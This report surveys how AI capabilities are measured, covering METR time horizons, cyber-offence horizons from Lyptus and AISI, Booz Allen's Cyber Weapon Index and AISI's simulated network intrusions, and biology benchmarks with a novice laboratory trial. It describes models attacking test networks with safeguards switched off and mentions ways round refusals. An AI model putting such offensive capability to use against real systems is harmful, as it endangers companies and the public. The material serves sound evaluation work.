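A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone trying to misuse a model therefore can't rely on repeated attempts, because the task may be one that the model never completes.

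### METR's 2025 comparison across domains

METR's original tasks were nearly all software and research engineering. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of running new experiments. Where METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

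| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

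In computer use, the best models could manage only tasks that take people a minute or two. Their reasoning was not necessarily weak, since the makers of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A better clicking tool might have lengthened the time horizon considerably, but METR doubted that inaccurate clicking explained the poor results on the other test, which didn't depend on images.

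METR used human working time as the unit in every domain, but the times came from different kinds of people. For a mathematics contest, it estimated how long each question would take someone who ranked in about the top 250 in the United States, and noted that the times would be shorter for the very best contestants. For computer use, it took the length of recorded demonstrations. A 100-minute horizon in mathematics and a two-minute horizon in computer use therefore reflect different kinds of people as well as different tasks.

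The method also works only if longer tasks are harder. On a video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a video's length has little effect on how hard the questions about it are. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25.

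Ordinary office work may fail this requirement. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes a study by MIT researchers of about 3,000 tasks from the labour market, with 17,000 evaluations by people who do such work. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models had a success rate of 50% on tasks that take a week and 70% on tasks that take an hour. If a week means 40 working hours, these rates imply a slope of about 0.16, well below METR's cutoff. The horizon for office work would then be 40 times as long at 50% success as at 70%, compared with less than three times as long at METR's usual slope.

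### METR's figures in 2026

In early 2026, the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few long tasks and the model completed most of them. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

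On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

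The update also added open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of their designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks whose results a computer can check, and a model with that horizon may still fail at a shorter task that calls for judgement.

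METR warns against applying its figures to other fields. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Laboratory projects and cyberattacks on real companies are both messy in this sense.

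### Horizons for cyberattack

Cyber offence is the risk domain with the most work on time horizons. In mid-2025, Sean Peters applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks. The best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans six minutes, and this time horizon was doubling about every five months (Peters, 2025, *extending cyber task horizons*). Grants that funded his move into AI safety research led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit (Peters, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*).

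Lyptus published a larger study in 2026, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts who helped calibrate the human times. It found that models' 50% time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

Those horizons are about 30 times as long as the six minutes that Peters measured some eight months earlier. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon should have grown less than threefold in that time. Models may have improved faster than the trend, but much of the difference probably comes from the change of method. The earlier tests gave models a single attempt. They also used human times anchored to the fastest teams in hacking contests, which makes tasks look shorter and so shortens the model's horizon. In a discussion of Peters (2025), *ai task length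 horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that this could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

A model's horizon also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. Testers usually limit how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it may use on each task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens. At the rate of progress Lyptus found, an increase that large would otherwise take about ten months of new models.

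The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the cyber horizon at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were substantially above that trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

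AISI's tasks were no longer long enough to measure the limits of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI calculate one and compare models on equal terms, but AISI acknowledges that the resulting estimates understate what models can do.

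A fixed token limit may also understate the rate of progress. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, newer models made better use of large token budgets than older ones. If so, a fixed limit holds back the newest models most, and the measured trend is too slow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the higher limit cost only about \$10, so an attacker could easily afford more computing than the published horizons assume.

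AISI cautions that these gains may not extend beyond cyber tasks, and METR's results suggest they don't hold for all software work. A larger token limit could therefore lengthen horizons much more in one domain than in another, and no single limit is neutral between them.

Human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much these times matter. The table compares those results with the effects of the token limit and the required success rate.

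| Change in the method | Effect on the 50% horizon, unless stated otherwise |
|---|---|
| Token limit raised from 2 to 10 million (GPT-5.3 Codex, cyber) | 3.4 times as long |
| Requiring 50% success instead of 80%, at a slope of 0.6 | about 5 times as long as the 80% horizon |
| All human times wrong by the typical spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28% to 47% longer |

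If these effects multiply, a team that used the larger token limit, the 50% standard and slower human experts could report a horizon nearly 40 times as long as another team's for the same model. Differences between domains therefore have to be very large to be distinguishable from differences in method.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

On METR's chart, each doubling of the horizon takes up the same distance. Readers will naturally assume that going from three minutes to 30 is as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

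In METR's formula, every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$, whose slope could vary as long as the curve never fell. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore required a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

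To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves on some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their estimates did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the finding affects the history of the trend more than the latest figures. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

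They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these estimates, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore have been tracking an abstract ability, much like a capability index, with hours as convenient labels. Hours have a true zero and equal units when they measure the length of a task, but not necessarily when they stand for ability.

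Gregory Lewis (2026) is more sceptical. In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, he argues that benchmark data may be only ordinal, in which case they can't show how fast AI is progressing. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is a partial answer, because it shows where equal multiples of time correspond to very unequal steps in difficulty. But it covers only one set of software tasks. For hacking, the flat stretch could be somewhere else, or there could be several. If cyber tasks of one to eight hours were all about equally difficult, a small improvement would raise a model's cyber horizon from one hour to eight, and cyber ability would seem to have moved far ahead of software ability. The same could happen with software tasks longer than those in METR's suite, since nobody can know the shape of the curve there in advance.

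### An hour of hacking and an hour in the laboratory

Even if time horizons measured ability perfectly, tasks that take people equally long wouldn't be equally dangerous. Running a known attack against an unpatched server may take minutes and shut down a hospital, while a harmless task can take a competent programmer a week.

Some harm comes from repeating short tasks rather than completing long ones. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, which is sensible for measuring ability. But an attacker who breaks into 1,000 poorly defended small companies is also repeating a short task. As computing gets cheaper, such attacks could do far more damage while the time horizon stays the same.

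The success rate that matters also differs between domains. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can easily try again and see at once whether an attack worked. In a laboratory, a failed step can waste weeks of work and scarce materials, and the mistake might not show until much later. If a project has 20 steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 1% of the time unless someone notices and corrects the failures. A 50% horizon may therefore be the better guide for cyber offence, but a much stricter standard may be needed for biology. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

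Physical work is hard to measure in human working time. Growing cells can take several days, but a scientist spends perhaps an hour of that at the bench. Counting the whole period would make the task look very long, while counting only the hour would leave out the wait, during which the culture can fail. A language model also can't handle the cells itself, so a test would have to cover planning and troubleshooting or measure how much the model helps a person. Nguyen and Fithian similarly think human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robotics tasks.

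None of the horizon studies described here covers laboratory biology. METR's 2025 comparison included science questions and listed ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, among possible future experiments. ProtocolQA would give a horizon for written problems about experiments, but its hours would still not be comparable with Lyptus's hours of hacking.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* also argues that human hours aren't yet a valid measure across diverse cognitive tasks. It proposes rating questions by how many people in the world could answer them. On a scale with base 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question. The researchers use language models to extrapolate from school and psychological tests to the whole population, which adds uncertainty. Even so, how few people can do a task may be more relevant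 to misuse than how long it takes. Copying out a long document takes hours, but almost anyone can do it, whereas an expert may spot the fault in a failed experiment within minutes. A model that can find the fault removes a bigger obstacle than one that can copy the document, even though the task is shorter.

### Do growth rates compare better than levels?

Doubling times avoid some of these problems. If every human expert in one domain took twice as long as METR assumed, every horizon would double, but the time from one doubling to the next would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

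| Tasks | Measured by | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 7 months |
| Software | AISI, from METR's data | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Cyber | Lyptus | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Cyber | Lyptus | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| Cyber | AISI | late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |

The fairest comparison in the table is between AISI's two figures, which use the same success rate and nearly the same period. Software seems slightly ahead, at 4.2 months against 4.7 for cyber. But leaving out any one model could move the cyber figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so there's no good evidence that the two rates differ. Lyptus's two figures show that the choice of period makes a much larger difference.

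A growth rate is also less reliable if the error in human times changes with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had assigned stronger experts to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. If measured time grew only as true time to the power 0.8, a horizon that doubles every four months would appear to double every five. Flat stretches in the difficulty curve can distort the rate in the opposite direction, by making the horizon grow quickly while ability improves steadily.

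Growth rates are still better for comparing the pace of progress in two domains, provided that the tests use similar periods, budgets and success rates. To use them to warn of danger, an analyst also needs to know how long a task a model must complete before serious harm becomes possible. Suppose the horizon is ten hours in both cyber offence and biology and doubles every five months in each. If the threshold is 40 hours in cyber offence and 640 hours in biology, models will reach the first in ten months and the second in 30. Those thresholds would have to come from studies of real attacks and laboratory work.

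## Ranking models on cyberattack ability

Ranking models within one domain avoids weighing one kind of harm against another. Cyberattack is a good domain for this because testers can build a company network, let a model attack it, and check the network's records to see how far the model got. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, did this with 18 models in 2026 and ranked them on a Cyber Weapon Index. The UK's AISI ran models through a series of simulated networks. Both tests separated strong models from weak ones, but they ranked two of the leading models in opposite order.

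### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the index as the average of two scores. The first measures whether a model can find security flaws in finished software without seeing the source code. Each model examined a small program in which the testers had planted a flaw, and a large library in real use with a previously unknown flaw.

The second score measures how far a model gets in a complete intrusion. Booz Allen divided an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about a network to taking administrative control of it, and gave more points for getting further. Each model tried the intrusion with and without login credentials. Booz Allen based the points on what the network's logs and sensors recorded, not on the model's own report.

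| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Other machines |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Other machines |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
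| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Credentials |
| 8 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | 34 | Other machines |
| 9 | Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 | 33 | Foothold |
| 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 | Other machines |
| 11 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | Entry |
| 12 | Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 34 | 17 | Credentials |
| 13 | MiniMax-M3 | 0 | 31 | 15 | Entry |
| 14 | Nemotron-Super | 0 | 31 | 15 | Entry |
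| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Entry |
| 16 | GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 22 | 11 | Entry |
| 17 | Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 19 | 9 | Entry |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 | None |

Claude Mythos scored highest at both intrusion and finding flaws, so it would rank first under any weighting. The equal weights do affect how models below it rank. Muse Spark 1.1 was second at intrusion and ninth at finding flaws, while Kimi K3 was eighth at intrusion and fourth at finding flaws. With equal weights, both score 38 on the index.

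A model that gets further in an attack doesn't always score higher. GLM-5.2 took full control of the network but scored 47 for intrusion, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 and never got past obtaining credentials. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, was puzzled that Booz Allen listed several models as reaching the objective but said that only one could complete the attack. He concluded that a model has to take control reliably to get full marks. That's a sensible way to score ability, but an attacker who can easily try again may care more about a model's best attempt than its average one.

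Booz Allen repeated every test but doesn't say how many times, and it gives no error margins. The models in fourth to seventh place are only two points apart, so their order may well be due to chance. The description of the flaw-finding test is also hard to reconcile with the table. According to the text, models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but in the table eight of the 18 scored zero.

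Booz Allen added new results to the report in September and stated that they superseded the original rankings where noted. As Sanabria reads the charts, GPT-6 Astra became the second model, after Mythos, to complete the attack reliably in that round, and three others completed it occasionally. By October 28, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with four newcomers in the top ten: Claude Opus 5 (first), GPT-6.1 Sol (fourth), Ember-1 (fifth) and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash (seventh). A model can fall several places as newcomers enter the ranking without becoming any less dangerous. The best intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70.

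Refusals also affected the October results. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because Booz Allen had no specially authorised account with their developers, and the ranking marks such models with an asterisk. Their intrusion results show what an ordinary customer could get them to do, which may be much less than they are capable of. In the August tests, OpenAI's general model refused one task that its cyber-tuned version carried out with the same instructions.

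### What a harness did to the ranking

Booz Allen deliberately tested the models without the harness of tools and memory that developers normally build around them. Each model controlled an attacking computer by issuing one command at a time. The firm then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and found that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, points out that Sonnet had ranked 15th without the harness. Its score was 13, against 80 for Mythos.

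A ranking of bare models therefore measures how much each can do without engineering help. That matters if the attacker is an amateur who uses a model without a harness. It's a poor guide to what a skilled group could do with the same models, and even an amateur may be able to download a harness someone else has built. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, similarly argues that earlier models with a good harness could already do much of the same work as Mythos, and that the change is that the work now takes little engineering.

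One result isn't enough to tell how harnesses would change the whole ranking. Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet or Mythos with that harness, and it says it doesn't know how far open-weight or Chinese models would get with harnesses optimised for them. A harness might lift every model by a similar amount and preserve the order. Or it might help weaker models most, since a model that already plans well and recovers from its mistakes has less to gain. In that case the large gaps in the table would shrink, and some models could swap places.

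Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the index. Booz Allen (2026) announced the index together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. The report recommends more testing, binding deadlines for critical infrastructure and defences of the kind the firm sells. Booz Allen says these defences cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason to want to know the number of runs and have someone else check the results.

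### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's tests offer a partial check. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and the model starts with a way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder.

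Booz Allen ranked the two models in the opposite order, scoring Mythos 80 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46. Both rankings may be right, because the two evaluations used different networks and Booz Allen's index also includes a separate test of finding flaws, on which Mythos did far better. Neither ranking shows which model is better at hacking in general.

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a much harder network. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers for the model to find, and it has stronger security controls. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses,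 ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before in its simulated networks.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is too large to be luck. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 100% for its true success rate. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts, five failures would give an interval that ends at about 52%.

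Both Astra models succeeded every time, so their success rates don't show which is the stronger attacker. Time and cost suggest that it is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose medians for both were well under half those of its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50.

The task was easier than a real attack on a similar company would be, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. If all three models had the same extra access, their ranking still holds. The error does more to weaken the claim that these models could break into a well-secured company from a normal starting point.

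### Whole attacks and separate puzzles

Most cyber benchmarks consist of separate puzzles, often called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to find hidden text. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, but an attack on a network requires a model to combine many skills, keep track of what it has learned and recover when something fails.

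Small differences on puzzles can become large ones over a whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and a model has the same independent chance at each. At 95% per step, it completes the attack about 19% of the time. At 99%, it does so about 72% of the time. A puzzle test would show these two models only four points apart. Real models can retry a step or look for another route, so the calculation exaggerates how easily they fail, but a puzzle score doesn't measure how well they recover.

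People can also interpret the result of a whole attack without knowing how the test was put together. A model either takes control of a network or doesn't, so a security team would understand "took control of this network in 12 of 12 runs", although the result still depends on the network. A score such as "solved 73% of the puzzles" depends on which puzzles were chosen, and adding easy ones raises every model's percentage.

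A pass-or-fail test gives little warning that models are close to passing. The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for its successors. Booz Allen shows partial progress by awarding points for each stage, though someone has to decide how much each stage is worth. Another option is to grade challenges by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations of OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, where they have to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

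| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was ahead at each of the first three levels, which supports the ranking from Zero Energy. The elite challenges leave room for later models to improve. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

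### RAND's study of novices

None of these tests includes a person. The research organisation RAND tested people to measure *uplift*, which is how much better they perform with a model than without one. Novices and more technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity, attempted a set of capture-the-flag challenges. They had eight hours and access to the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI help.

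*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, on the same challenges with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than \$20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

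The title's claim about novices is an inference, because RAND didn't repeat the study with new participants, but it's a fairly strong one, since the person in the second test contributed so little. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, though they acknowledge that installing it is still daunting for some people.

The comparison can't separate the effect of better models from that of a better harness. The participants had a chatbot that gave advice, while the later test used newer models that could also act on their own. Anyone who had run the older models as agents in 2025 might have seen some of the same improvement. The comparison is therefore an unfair way to rank the models of 2025 against those of 2026, though the cause of the improvement makes little difference when judging what an unskilled attacker can do today.

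### Conditions for a sound ranking

A fair ranking requires giving every model the same tasks and the same starting information. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) warns that published cyber benchmarks aren't directly comparable because their tasks, harnesses and definitions of success differ. In one experiment it cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it had a description of each flaw and 7% when it didn't. Testers also have to restore the environment after every run. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what another model had already done to the same target.

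Models should also be compared using the same harness and budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two of AISI's networks and found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget added about the same amount of progress, without leveling off. A model with a larger budget than its rivals could therefore lead for that reason alone. In a comparison Anthropic describes, every model used an identical harness, had up to 300 turns and made three attempts in each version of the test.

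An identical harness may suit one developer's models better than another's. Testers could instead build the best harness they can for each model, with equal effort and equal computing budgets. A common harness is better for comparing the models themselves, while tailored harnesses are closer to what a capable attacker would use. Booz Allen's table uses neither method, so readers can use it only to answer a narrower question than either method would address.

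Even large gaps can be due to chance when there are few runs. In tests that AISI reported in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The 95% intervals for their success rates overlap widely, at about 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large could appear about a quarter of the time. On ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, Siddik lists 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, each in its strongest configuration. That gap is only four percentage points, but it is larger than chance would normally produce.

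Intervals that don't overlap are a safe sign of a real difference, but a difference can be real even when they do overlap. To tell a 60% success rate from a 30% one, testers would need about 20 runs per model using the standard-error formula for the difference between two rates, or about 39 if they waited for the two intervals to separate. Extra runs on one network also don't show how the models would do on other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are good evidence about Zero Energy, but AISI has only that one network from which to judge how the model would do against well-secured companies in general.

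A ranking also needs a test that leaves the best models room to score higher. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Booz Allen's intrusion test may also have little room left, because Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt under both conditions. However, the highest intrusion score among American models is 86, and Booz Allen's description of the scoring doesn't explain what would earn the other 14 points.

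Testers should also record which version of a model they ranked. AISI's May results for Mythos Preview came from a later version than its earlier results. That version was the first to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

### What even a sound ranking leaves out

Tests run with safeguards off measure what a model can do for someone who has bypassed the safeguards, but not how hard they are to bypass. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra, the more capable model at cyberattacks, therefore complied about a fifth as often as Sol. But a persistent attacker who finds one reliable way past the safeguards still gets Astra's full abilities.

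Defenders benefit from the same skills. In a two-week trial, AISI had several leading models search a test copy of its own research platform for security mistakes. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A model that rises in an attack ranking may therefore also reduce the number of easy targets. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests limited to offence don't measure this benefit, and that future tests should include people who can detect and respond to intrusions. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

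Attackers must also want what the model offers. Sanabria argues that most criminals are after easy money and still succeed by exploiting flaws that are years old, so they have little reason to pay for an AI model to find new ones. He also criticises the Cyber Weapon Index for omitting costs, since a bill of tens of thousands of dollars might deter many attackers. AISI's later figure of \$168 for a typical success on Zero Energy weakens that point for the newest models, at least when there are no safeguards to get past.

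Epoch AI mentions a related argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks but its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. Weak demand could explain that, but so could working safeguards, quick patching or the time criminals need to adopt a new tool. These explanations have very different implications for the next release. To choose between them, an analyst would need records of real attacks, including how many people attempt them and what they cost the victims.

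## Biology tests and laboratory trials

A model can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself on a simulated company network. Evaluators cannot test a biological attack this way because it requires manual work, equipment and weeks of waiting, and a realistic test would be dangerous. Most biology scores therefore come from written questions and computer exercises, and the best models now beat human experts on many of these. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with access to AI models completed the core work about as rarely as novices with only the internet.

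### Scores above the experts

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off. These are its scores on four question tests.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% |
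| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with certain pathogens | 64.7% |
| World Class Biology | Rare, advanced knowledge | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the virology test, and none of the experts who took it did better. On the other three tests, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

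The comparison with experts has a weakness, though, because SecureBio often gave each expert only some of the questions, and a score on a small set is partly luck.

Scores on many of these tests also have little room left to rise. A SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as pretty much saturated in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

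### How good were the experts?

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting around the safety screening of DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. The paper describes its expert baseline in unusual detail. The experts were biologists with a doctorate or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming. For each task, they had up to five hours, were paid \$200 and could not use AI.

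Between nine and 13 experts attempted each task, and their average scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Every model beat the median expert on every task for which it had a score. On the DNA design task, however, the median expert appears to have scored about zero. The published average, error margin and percentiles are consistent with seven of the 12 experts scoring about zero, four scoring about 0.75 and one getting full marks. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, scored 0.76 and 0.75 on this task. Qwen3.5 beat 11 of the 12 experts and Kimi K2.5 beat only seven, because four experts had scores so close to theirs.

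Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may have put the experts at a disadvantage. Biologists would normally use a dedicated design tool for some of this work instead of writing a program, and several experts made coding errors. The result is good evidence that models can do these tasks, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better than the experts.

### The trial with 153 novices

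*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with such scores help beginners. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The 77 in the second could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without safety classifiers.

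The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

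| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the main outcome. The group with AI models completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, according to a calculation they made afterwards.

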